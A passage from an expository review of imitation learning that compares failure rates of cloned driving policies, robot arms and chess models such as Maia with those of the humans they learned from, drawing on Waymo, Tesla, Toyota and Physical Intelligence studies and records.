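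The prediction rests on very few crashes, however. The study's test statistic for the Gaussian version is the difference between observed and expected crashes divided by the square root of the expected number. If the same formula produced the power-law version's statistic of 0.88, that simulation covered only about 1.3 million miles and had about four crashes. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.8 to 8 crashes per million miles. The benchmark also appears to be a general crash rate rather than one from the highways in the recordings, so the people and the simulated drivers did not face the same cases.

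NeuralNDE's learned model produced too many crashes, and an acceptance rate can only remove crashes. NeuralNDE therefore cannot have needed one because its Gaussian model, too, had underestimated danger, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Both simulators drew their vehicles' movements from Gaussians, but NeuralNDE's model produced far too many crashes and the other simulator produced none. The type of road may explain much of the difference. On a highway, vehicles mostly travel in the same direction with long gaps between them, so a crash usually requires an extreme action, which a Gaussian almost never produces. In a busy roundabout, paths cross at close range, and a slight misjudgment in an ordinary movement can cause a crash.

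## Driving policies learned from human drivers

Cars in a traffic simulator should crash about as often as people do, but a self-driving car needs a driving policy (the program that chooses its steering and speed) that crashes less often. Developers have tried to produce one by imitation since the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van from camera images. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık et al., 2020) counts ALVINN among the first uses of imitation learning in driving. Pomerleau soon found that recordings of competent driving contained almost no examples of getting back on course, a gap that later caused problems for the flight clones. He filled it by shifting and rotating each camera image to make it look as if the van had drifted, then pairing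 the new image with a calculated steering correction.

Thirty years later, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo had far more data, but it had the same gap. They trained their policy, ChauffeurNet (2018), on about 30 million examples, equal to some 60 days of continuous driving. Even with that much data, plain behavioural cloning could not handle complex situations. So they took recorded stretches of driving, moved the car off its path partway through, and drew a smooth route back. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

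In both systems, the recoveries came from geometry, as did the last-moment corrections in NeuralNDE, the roundabout simulator. How well such a car recovers from a drift is therefore weak evidence of what it learned from people.

### Good predictions from the wrong cues

A clone can also learn the wrong reason for a driver's action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The light and the braking almost always coincide in the recordings, so a clone can predict most braking from the light and ignore a pedestrian ahead. When the clone drives, the light comes on only if the clone has already braked, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

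Giving a clone, a model trained to copy a demonstrator's actions, more information can make it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues cite driving results in which models that also received the car's recent history predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove worse. They reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by showing each clone its demonstrator's previous action. The demonstrators in these experiments were trained programs, so the experiments explain how the error arises but don't measure how often it would make a clone of a person crash.

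In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana and colleagues reported a related fault they called the inertia problem, in which cloned drivers sometimes stopped and did not start again. If a human driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the log records the driver's action ten times a second, the driver stays stopped in 299 of the 300 entries and presses the accelerator in one. A model that predicts "stay stopped" whenever the car's speed is zero is right for 99.7% of those entries, but its car never leaves the junction. Choosing actions at random according to the learned frequencies would not fix this, because the car would then move off after 30 seconds on average, whatever colour the light was.

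A person who misses a green light usually loses a few seconds, so human drivers hardly ever show this failure in its full form. But Codevilla and colleagues trained their clones on a scripted autopilot in a simulator, and didn't measure how often human drivers fail. They also found that clones trained on the same data could perform quite differently depending on the network's random starting values and the order of the examples. Averaging over several clones can hide this erratic behaviour.

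Some situations are hard to copy even with the right cues. Cao and colleagues describe a left turn across oncoming traffic, with a truck blocking the view. The driver should go if the oncoming car is slow but wait if it is slightly faster. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so an imitator may respond to an in-between speed with an in-between action, such as creeping into the junction, which is worse than either going or waiting. Cao and colleagues propose training separate imitators of timid and aggressive driving and using reinforcement learning to decide when to switch between them. In their simulated near-accidents, this was safer and more efficient than imitation alone.

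### Waymo's comparison of easy and hard segments

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on how cloned driving policies perform as situations get harder. The researchers, most of them at Waymo, had over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. They used 6.4 million segments for training and had a classifier grade a separate 4 million by difficulty. The classifier estimated how likely one of Waymo's own planning programs was to crash or nearly crash in a simulation of each segment. The grades therefore measure difficulty for that program, and people might struggle with different segments.

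They compared four ways of training. One was behavioural cloning. Another was MGAIL, a variant of GAIL that uses the simulator's equations to work out how the imitator should change its actions. The third, SAC, was reinforcement learning without any copying. The fourth, BC-SAC, combined cloning with reinforcement learning by looking for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

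The first term is the total reward $R$ over a rollout, with later rewards counting for less because $\gamma$ is below 1. The second is the usual cloning objective on the human recordings $D$, weighted by $\lambda$. The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car keeps at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and falls steadily as the car gets closer. The policy learns the rest of its driving style from the human examples. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones the reward is the main guide.

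The table gives the percentage of segments in which the car collided or left the road at least once. All four models trained on the hardest 10% of segments, which gave the best results overall. The last column shows how far the car got along the route relative to the human driver.

| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
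| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC (cloning and reward) | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

Lu and colleagues report that BC-SAC reduced failures on the hardest segments by over 38%. That figure matches the comparison with MGAIL, which failed on 4.21% of them, while BC-SAC failed on 2.59%. The reduction is 55% compared with plain cloning.

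BC-SAC's failure rate also varied less with difficulty. Its standard deviation across difficulty levels was 0.37 percentage points, against 1.29 for cloning and 0.78 for MGAIL. Some of that is automatic, because halving every failure rate also halves the spread. But the spread fell by 71%, while the failure rates in the table fell by between 23% and 55%, so BC-SAC did narrow the gap between easy and hard cases. The standard deviation doesn't measure whether a car behaves the same way when it meets the same case twice.

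Training on ordinary driving made the imitators less even still. A clone trained on all segments failed in 4.35% of ordinary test segments and 9.74% of the hardest. For MGAIL the rates were 2.48% and 7.28%. BC-SAC, trained on the same data, went only from 3.35% to 3.72%. (The ordinary test segments came from a different batch of recordings than the graded ones, so these ratios are approximate.)

The comparison of MGAIL with BC-SAC comes closest to showing equal failure rates on average but unequal rates on the hardest segments. Across all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often, but the difference was within the variation between training runs. On the hardest 1%, its failure rate was well over 50% higher than BC-SAC's. Testing only on ordinary driving would have given no reason to prefer BC-SAC. However, BC-SAC covered less of the route, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. Lu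 and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making safety much worse.

The two models also failed in different ways. In a sample of 40 failures for each, MGAIL clipped something it was passing in 16 cases and left the road in eight, compared with eight and two for BC-SAC. Lu and colleagues suggest that MGAIL isn't sensitive to slight contact during otherwise realistic driving because it has no explicit penalty for collisions. A clone's loss has the same weakness, since a path that clears a parked car by a hand's width is numerically almost the same as one that scrapes it.

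Fifteen of BC-SAC's 40 failures, and six of MGAIL's, happened instead because the other vehicles and pedestrians in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and could not react. If the car braked where the human driver had kept going, the vehicle behind might drive into it. Lu and colleagues kept segments short to limit this problem, but it still inflates every failure rate in the table, and more so for policies that depart from the human path.

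Lu and colleagues didn't measure how often human drivers failed on the same segments, and an outside estimate is a poor substitute. A segment covers about 90 metres at 20 miles an hour. At the San Francisco rate of 65 crashes per million miles, people would crash in about one segment in 280,000, while the clone failed in one in 27. Much of that gap probably comes from the test. If labelling errors were as common in Lu and colleagues' recordings as Cornelisse found them to be in Waymo's public dataset, the human drivers might have scored no better than the clone. Running the original trajectories through the same collision check would have shown how the human drivers scored.

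More recent tests also suggest that adding reinforcement learning reduces collisions, but they too lack a measured human collision rate for comparison. *RAD* (2025), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the company Horizon Robotics, describes a policy that first learned from human driving and then trained with rewards in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. In simulated runs on stretches chosen for their high risk of collision, it collided about a third as often as policies trained only by imitation. Other road users again replayed their recorded movements.

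### Tesla's driver assistance on public roads

On real roads, other drivers do react, and failures have consequences. Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot mainly keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) also turns, changes lanes and handles junctions. Both require a person to supervise.

Tesla's FSD may be the largest use of imitation on public roads. The 2024 release notes for version 12 describe a single neural network for city driving that trained on millions of video clips and replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Tesla has since presented a learned driving simulator that it says can also support reinforcement learning. Tesla has not published how it selects the clips, how good the drivers in them were, or how much of the current system's behaviour comes from rewards.

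In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), it was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. NHTSA is also looking at Tesla's driverless taxis, a separate service. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that about 1,000 of them exceed speed limits in school zones, with four reported incidents and no crashes.

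*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes with Teslas that were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In New Jersey, a Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man, and the company's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on, according to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deaths, based on federal filings.

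The stationary cars resemble cases of the inertia problem, but the public records don't establish the cause because Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops. Labels such as "Autopilot or FSD" also leave unclear which system was driving. Even if a system was engaged, it may not have contributed to the crash. Federal investigators found that the driver of a Tesla that killed a woman in her home had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

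Lists of crashes also aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, which requires the miles driven with each system on comparable roads. Even an accurate crash rate would describe the car and its supervisor together. If a policy makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 999 out of 1,000 errors, the car crashes once in a million miles. A policy that errs once every 100,000 miles crashes just as often if its driver catches nine errors out of ten. Supervision may hide most of the failures that would distinguish the policy from the people it learned from, or add some if drivers stop paying attention.

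### Waymo's crash record and recalls

Waymo's taxis have no driver to catch errors, and the company publishes a crash comparison with people. The latest figures, which Waymo released in September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
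| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. It does not correct the figures for serious crashes or crashes that set off airbags, so those comparisons may understate the human rate.

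The reduction is larger for serious crashes than for minor ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the cars had replaced many small human errors with a few disastrous ones. The published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58 expected from human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison at this mileage, since there is only a little over one per 100 million miles on US roads.

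Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark, and two that involved no other vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, compared with an expected 72. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so some of the 88 are cases in which a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

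This comparison leaves out some of Waymo's most noticeable failures because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes. According to NHTSA, the company recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving. The Washington Times (2026) reports that cars in the Phoenix area did so five times on April 19, and that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones on May 18. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. This kind of error is highly repeatable because one fault can affect a whole fleet running the same software.

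The problem persisted, and in November California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways over a series of similar incidents. The company then stopped freeway driving across the country. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two later recalls. One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no remedy ready but reported no collisions or injuries. The other came after a crash in which a car had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet.

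Two earlier recalls concerned other unusual situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated its software to fix the school-bus fault, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked in 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported violations happened after the update.

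These recalls show that a driving system with a low crash rate can still fail repeatedly in particular situations. Some of the failures may be ones no human would make, but people also drive past stopped school buses and into floods. A recall doesn't require a comparison with how often people do this, so the recalls don't show that these failures are more common in driving systems than among human drivers.

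It is also unclear from the record what imitation contributed. Waymo has published research on imitation, including ChauffeurNet and the work of Lu and colleagues, but neither describes the software in its taxis. In December 2025 Waymo described a system that learns from recorded driving and from reinforcement learning in simulation, with a separate layer on the car that checks planned movements before the car makes them. The cars also have sensors that cover all directions and, according to Quartz (2026), drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Any of these could lower the crash rate, and the construction-zone fault could come from recognition, the rewards used in reinforcement learning or the recorded driving examples.

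The human benchmark covers all local drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, whereas a company can choose whose driving its policy learns from. A policy could therefore crash less often than the public but more often than the people it learned from. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but it says there is no crash rate for such drivers because there is no reliable count of the miles they drive.

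## Robot arms trained from human teleoperation

The people who teach robot arms are much easier to test than the drivers in a city, because researchers know who they are and could ask them to do the same task at the same table as the robot. Few studies do this, and the demonstrations rarely show how often the operators failed.

### How failed attempts disappear

Most demonstrations for robot arms come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the arm remotely while a computer records the camera images, the arm's position and the person's commands. Operators sometimes fail. In tests of a force-feedback system described in *TriPilot-FF* (2026), operators completed four of five runs in a kitchen and all five in a tool room, where each run was a long series of chores without a reset.

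However, failed attempts often don't reach the training data. *SuperSuit* (2026), which describes another teleoperation system, defines the speed of data collection as the number of valid recordings divided by the total time, including time spent on failed and aborted attempts. A failure therefore counts only as lost time. MimicGen also discards failures.

Suppose an operator makes 250 attempts, fails 50 times and keeps only the 200 successes. The operator failed 20% of the time, but the dataset contains no failures. A robot that learns from these recordings and fails 10% of the time will seem less reliable than the operator, although it fails half as often.

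Discarding an attempt that ended with a dropped cup is sensible, because a clone would copy the drop. But discarding failures makes examples of recovery even scarcer than they were in the recordings of skilled pilots and drivers. The only ones left are from successful attempts in which the operator fumbled and tried again. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) recommend adding random noise to some of the expert's actions during the demonstration, so that the recording includes corrections. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) describes a way to trace a robot's successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them most. Researchers can then select demonstrations by their effect on the robot instead of by whether the operator succeeded.

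Clumsy demonstrations can be useful. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected recordings from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators. In a simulated task that involved fitting a square nut over a rod, they added 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair to 100 from the experienced pair. The success rate of an imitation model without memory fell from 59% to 47%, but that of a model with a memory of earlier steps rose from 66% to 73%. The larger dataset may explain that improvement, so it isn't clear that the model learned from how the operators recovered from mistakes.

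The same study includes a rare dataset in which the demonstrator's failure rate is known exactly. From each of 100 starting positions, an operator recorded one run that put a drink can in the correct bin and one that deliberately threw it outside, so a faithful copy would fail half the time. The plain clone's reported success rate was 64%, but Mandlekar and colleagues tested dozens of saved versions of each model, 50 times each, and reported the best result. If every version had a true success rate of 50%, the best score would still be about 65% by luck. The clone may therefore have copied the operator's failure rate almost exactly instead of failing less often. Reporting the best version also inflates the other simulated success rates in the study.

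### Averaging between valid actions

The averaging that can make a robot miss both the handle and the rim of a cup can also cause collisions. Suppose half the operators steer an arm around an obstacle on the left, recorded as −1, and half on the right, recorded as +1. A model that outputs a single number $a$ and trains on squared error has an average loss of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2=a^2+1$$

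The loss is lowest at $a=0$, which steers the arm straight into the obstacle. Always going left would be safe, but its loss is 2, twice as high. More demonstrations don't help if they still split evenly between left and right.

One remedy for averaging is to have the model output several bell curves, each with its own probability, and draw an action from one of them. When Mandlekar and colleagues had the model output a single action instead, success rates fell for models trained on data from several operators. The largest drop, 58% in relative terms, was on a task in which one arm hands a hammer to another. Averaging probably contributed to the drops, though the experiment did not isolate its effect.

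Diffusion policies, which are now common in robotics, handle several valid actions in another way. In training, the computer takes a recorded action $A$, adds random noise $\epsilon$, and adjusts a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to estimate that noise by minimising

$$\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(O,\,A+\epsilon,\,k)\right\|^2$$

where $O$ is what the robot's sensors register and $k$ indicates how much noise the computer added. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in several steps.

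This loss is also a squared error, so the network still predicts an average, but that average changes as the noise decreases. A very noisy action could have come from either side of the obstacle, so the network's first estimate falls between the two. Once most of the noise is gone, a value of −0.6 almost certainly came from −1, and the next step moves it further left. The random starting point largely determines which side the arm takes.

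Many diffusion policies also use action chunking: they predict a sequence of actions and carry out part of it before predicting again. This keeps the arm on one course for a while, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it can also limit compounding error in some systems. But the policy samples each chunk separately, so an arm that has started to pass an obstacle on the left may switch to a chunk that passes on the right, and hit the obstacle as it changes course.

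The mismatch between loss and success that Park and Levine found with scripted demonstrators also occurs with human ones. Mandlekar and colleagues found that the version of a model with the lowest loss on held-back demonstrations succeeded 10% to 100% less often than the best version, where 100% means it never succeeded.

### Toyota's blind trials

The most careful tests of robot arms trained by imitation are in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025). A large behaviour model (LBM) learns many tasks by imitation, and developers can then fine-tune it for one of them. The team trained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with policies trained on a single task. Evaluators ran the policies in random order without knowing which one they were testing, and used a reference image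 to restore the same starting scene for each. The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation.

Fine-tuned LBMs did better overall than single-task policies. On real robots, for example, one put a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table in 82% of trials, compared with 44% for the single-task policy. The differences are more informative than the absolute rates, because the team chose tasks hard enough to give success rates of around 50%.

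Some of the failures were very unlike human ones. In a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, a fine-tuned large behaviour model (LBM) succeeded 33.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a policy trained only on that task. In 89 of the LBM's 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. This freezing disappeared when the team changed the lighting, colours and textures, so distribution shift cannot explain it.

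The likely cause is that many demonstrations began with a pause, while the operator had not started moving or the control software was still loading. These pauses made up 11.7% of the team's simulated data. As with the cars that never moved off, a model can predict its demonstrator well by staying still. Removing the pauses from the initial training data made the robots start sooner, but the LBMs without fine-tuning then did the wrong task more often. The team suspects that the pauses had taught these models to pay attention to the written instruction, because different tasks began with identical-looking scenes. A person asked to turn over a cup might drop it, but probably wouldn't sit still until time ran out or move a banana instead. The freezing did not occur on real robots, where pauses made up only 3.3% of the data.

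A failure rate also depends on when a trial is ended. Evaluators of the real robots let a trial continue while the robot was making progress, and a fine-tuned LBM turned a mug the right way up in 88% of trials. Applying the simulator's time limit to the same recordings lowered the success rate to 50%. Human judgement also limits precision. When other reviewers checked about 27% of the real trials, they disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases. Failure rates much below that would be hard to measure with this kind of scoring, even with far more trials.

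The table gives the number of trials for each policy (or for the human operators) on one task under one set of conditions, and the failure rate that would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in that many trials.

| Test | Trials | Detectable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mandlekar and colleagues, simulated | 50 | 5.8% |
| Mandlekar and colleagues, real robot | 30 | 9.5% |
| Toyota team, simulated | 200 | 1.5% |
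| Toyota team, real robot | 50 | 5.8% |
| *TriPilot-FF*, human operators | 5 | 45% |

Comparing two failure rates takes many trials. With 50 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, two policies would have to differ by about 28 percentage points for a standard test to detect the difference 80% of the time. The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. The team compared policies only with each other, so its results don't show whether the robots failed more often than their operators would have.

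### Learning from the robot's own failures

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has added learning from experience to imitation. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. After the model is fine-tuned on demonstrations, the robot attempts the task itself. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failing.

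The researchers use these predictions to label every action as good or bad, depending on how it changed the robot's prospects. They label all human corrections as good. The model trains on all the actions with their labels, and when deployed it receives the "good" label as part of its input. Failed attempts stay in the data, but the labels let the model distinguish them from behaviour it should reproduce.

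This roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry. The version it was compared with was fine-tuned on demonstrations but had already had some reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't measure the improvement over imitation alone. The final model succeeded about 90% of the time or more on every task except the varied laundry. When assembling boxes, it failed mostly by running out of time.

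The method could also largely remove a particular repeated mistake. Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt in a position from which the earlier model often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of training with 600 attempts each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time, though the test used only one shirt and one starting position.

### Long runs and human yardsticks

Short trials can hide problems that build up, such as objects drifting out of reach, because someone tidies the scene before each attempt. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes having the robot repeat a task for an hour, with a reset only when necessary. The paper counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it. Even an hour without interventions is weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that averages three an hour would still go an hour without any about 5% of the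 time.

Physical Intelligence ran its robot for longer. Amin and colleagues report that it made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Some of the espresso attempts could still have failed. The time limit for a successful espresso was 200 seconds, so there was time for about 230 attempts in 13 hours. At a success rate of 90%, about 23 of them would fail.

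The public leaderboard PhAIL compares robots with a person. Its launch announcement, *introducing phail*, describes blind tests in which four vision-language-action models moved items from one container to another, with hundreds of runs per model. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), slides from a talk by PhAIL's makers, reports that as of April the best model worked at 5% of human throughput and that the average time between human assists was about four minutes, or about 120 assists in an eight-hour shift.

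There were so many interruptions that hundreds of runs are enough to show these robots were unreliable. But the human figure is for throughput and doesn't include a failure rate. It also matters how the person did the task. Someone picking up items by hand has an advantage over a robot's gripper, so a person operating the same arm remotely would be a fairer comparison.

### Detecting failures during a run

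Because failures are still common, researchers have developed monitors that raise an alarm while the robot is working. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the robot keeps changing its plan. In a task-progression failure, it acts consistently but fails the task, for example by stalling or confidently putting an object in the wrong place.

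Their test for erratic behaviour uses the overlap between action chunks. Each chunk covers more steps than the robot carries out, so the next chunk includes new predictions for some of the same moments. The monitor draws many possible chunks each time and measures how far the old and new distributions are from each other. If the robot carries out $k$ steps between predictions, the score after $j$ new predictions is

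$$\eta=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance, $\bar\pi_{ik}$ is the earlier distribution for the shared moments and $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$ is the later one. Alternating between left and right raises the score quickly. The alarm threshold is the score that only 5% of successful runs exceed.

A monitor could instead raise an alarm whenever the scene looks unlike the robot's earlier successes. In a simulated box-closing task, the policy succeeded in 91% of familiar cases but still succeeded in 41% of cases with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Monitors of this kind raised a false alarm on every success with an unfamiliar box. With the same boxes, the best version of the consistency test caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm on only 7% of successes.

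The consistency test did much worse on task-progression failures, catching only 44%. These failures can look like competent demonstrations because the robot moves smoothly and decisively, and only the result is wrong. Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model that watches video of the robot and judges whether it is making progress. Together the two monitors caught 93% of these failures, but adding the second raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. GPT-4o, one of the vision-language models they used, also took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too long to prevent a collision.

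The test on a real robot pushing a chair included only ten successful runs and ten failures. The combined monitor caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm. A monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

Examples of failure are also scarce for training the monitors that detect or predict a robot's failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) explains that producing such examples is often impossible because failing could endanger the robot and its surroundings, so its monitor is trained without any. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) addresses the same problem. The attempts that operators discard might help, but a robot that freezes or switches plans halfway is not failing in the way its operators did.

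False alarms become more of a problem as robots improve. Suppose a robot fails once in 100 runs and its monitor gives a false alarm on 5% of successes. In 1,000 runs, the robot will fail 10 times and the monitor will give about 50 false alarms. Even if the monitor also catches every failure, about five in six alarms will be false.

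## Models built to reproduce human mistakes: chess and psychology experiments

Chess websites keep every game, including the blunders, whereas robot operators' failed attempts rarely reach the training data. Chess programs far stronger than any person can grade every move. Researchers can therefore count the mistakes that people and the models trained to imitate them make in the same positions. Hardly any studies of cars or robot arms have made a similar comparison.

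A chess player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) equates a gap of 200 points with a win rate of roughly 75% for the stronger player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) counts a move as a blunder, or serious mistake, if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, as estimated with the chess engine Stockfish.

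### Maia and its successors

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe Maia, a set of models that imitate chess players at nine levels of skill. Each model learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. The network's design came from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, but Maia learned to predict people's moves by behavioural cloning. It outputs the move that it estimates a person is most likely to play, without searching through possible continuations.

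The standard measure of success is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the person played. Maia's best figure was 52.9%, and each version did best on players in or near its own band. The researchers also tested versions of Stockfish weakened by limiting how far ahead they could search. These matched at most about 41% of human moves and predicted strong players better than weak ones, so a weakened engine can lose as often as a beginner without making the same mistakes.

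Accuracy has risen since then. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that, on a shared test set, Maia scored 51.6%, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie 55.7% and their own Maia-3 57.1%. No model can reach 100%, since even the same person might play a different move on seeing a position again, as the research group behind Maia points out (CSSLab, 2020).

Human blunders are partly predictable. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, and tested it on equal numbers of blunders and other moves, so guessing would be right half the time. It was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given details such as the players' ratings and remaining time. Another network predicted whether more than 10% of players who reached a common position blundered there, and was right 76.9% of the time. CSSLab found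 that even when a player made a terrible mistake, such as giving away a queen, Maia's top choice was that exact mistake more than 25% of the time.

Other mistakes are habits of one person. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) reports that versions of Maia adapted to single players predicted those players' major mistakes better than the general model did.

The nine original Maias, each for a different rating band, were trained separately, which made them erratic as a group. According to Tang and colleagues, one Maia might handle a position correctly, the next one up might make a horrible mistake, and the one above that might get it right again. People improve more steadily. The original Maias' probability of playing the correct move rose consistently with skill in only 1% of a random sample of positions. Maia-2, a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs,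 raised this to 27%. The test is strict, because a position fails if the probability drops even slightly between neighbouring levels, and there is no matching figure for real players.

### Stronger than weak players, weaker than strong ones

In their launch post, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues claimed that every version of Maia plays above its rating band. They compared playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who average out one another's idiosyncratic mistakes. Researchers had seen the same clean-up effect in models trained to imitate pilots and crane operators.

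The weakest version of Maia is rated above the players it learned from, but the strongest is rated below them. One Lichess profile page lists Maia 1100 at 1510 in rapid games, about 400 points above its players. Lichess lists Maia 1900 at 1751, which is 150 to 250 points below the players it learned from. The two groups of players are 800 points apart, while the models that imitate them are only about 240 apart. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) also judged Maia 1900 clearly weaker than the players it learned from, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan.

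These ratings are only a rough guide, partly because Lichess rates each speed of game separately and Maia learned from several speeds. The researchers also removed moves made with less than 30 seconds left, when people often play almost at random. Removing them would tend to make every version stronger than the players it learned from, so it cannot explain why Maia 1900 is weaker.

A likelier explanation is that strong players think ahead. Jacob and colleagues combined Maia with a search through possible continuations that favoured the moves Maia predicted humans would play. The search raised Maia 1900's accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, and at some settings the combination won over 90% of its games against Maia alone. An expert who calculates will often reject a natural-looking move that loses a piece three moves later, but a network that imitates human moves without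 looking ahead may play it.

### What happens when a model always plays the commonest move

The success of the weaker Maias depends on how a model turns its probabilities into moves. If a model gives move $a$ the probability $p(a)$, its sampling temperature $\tau$ changes that probability to

$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

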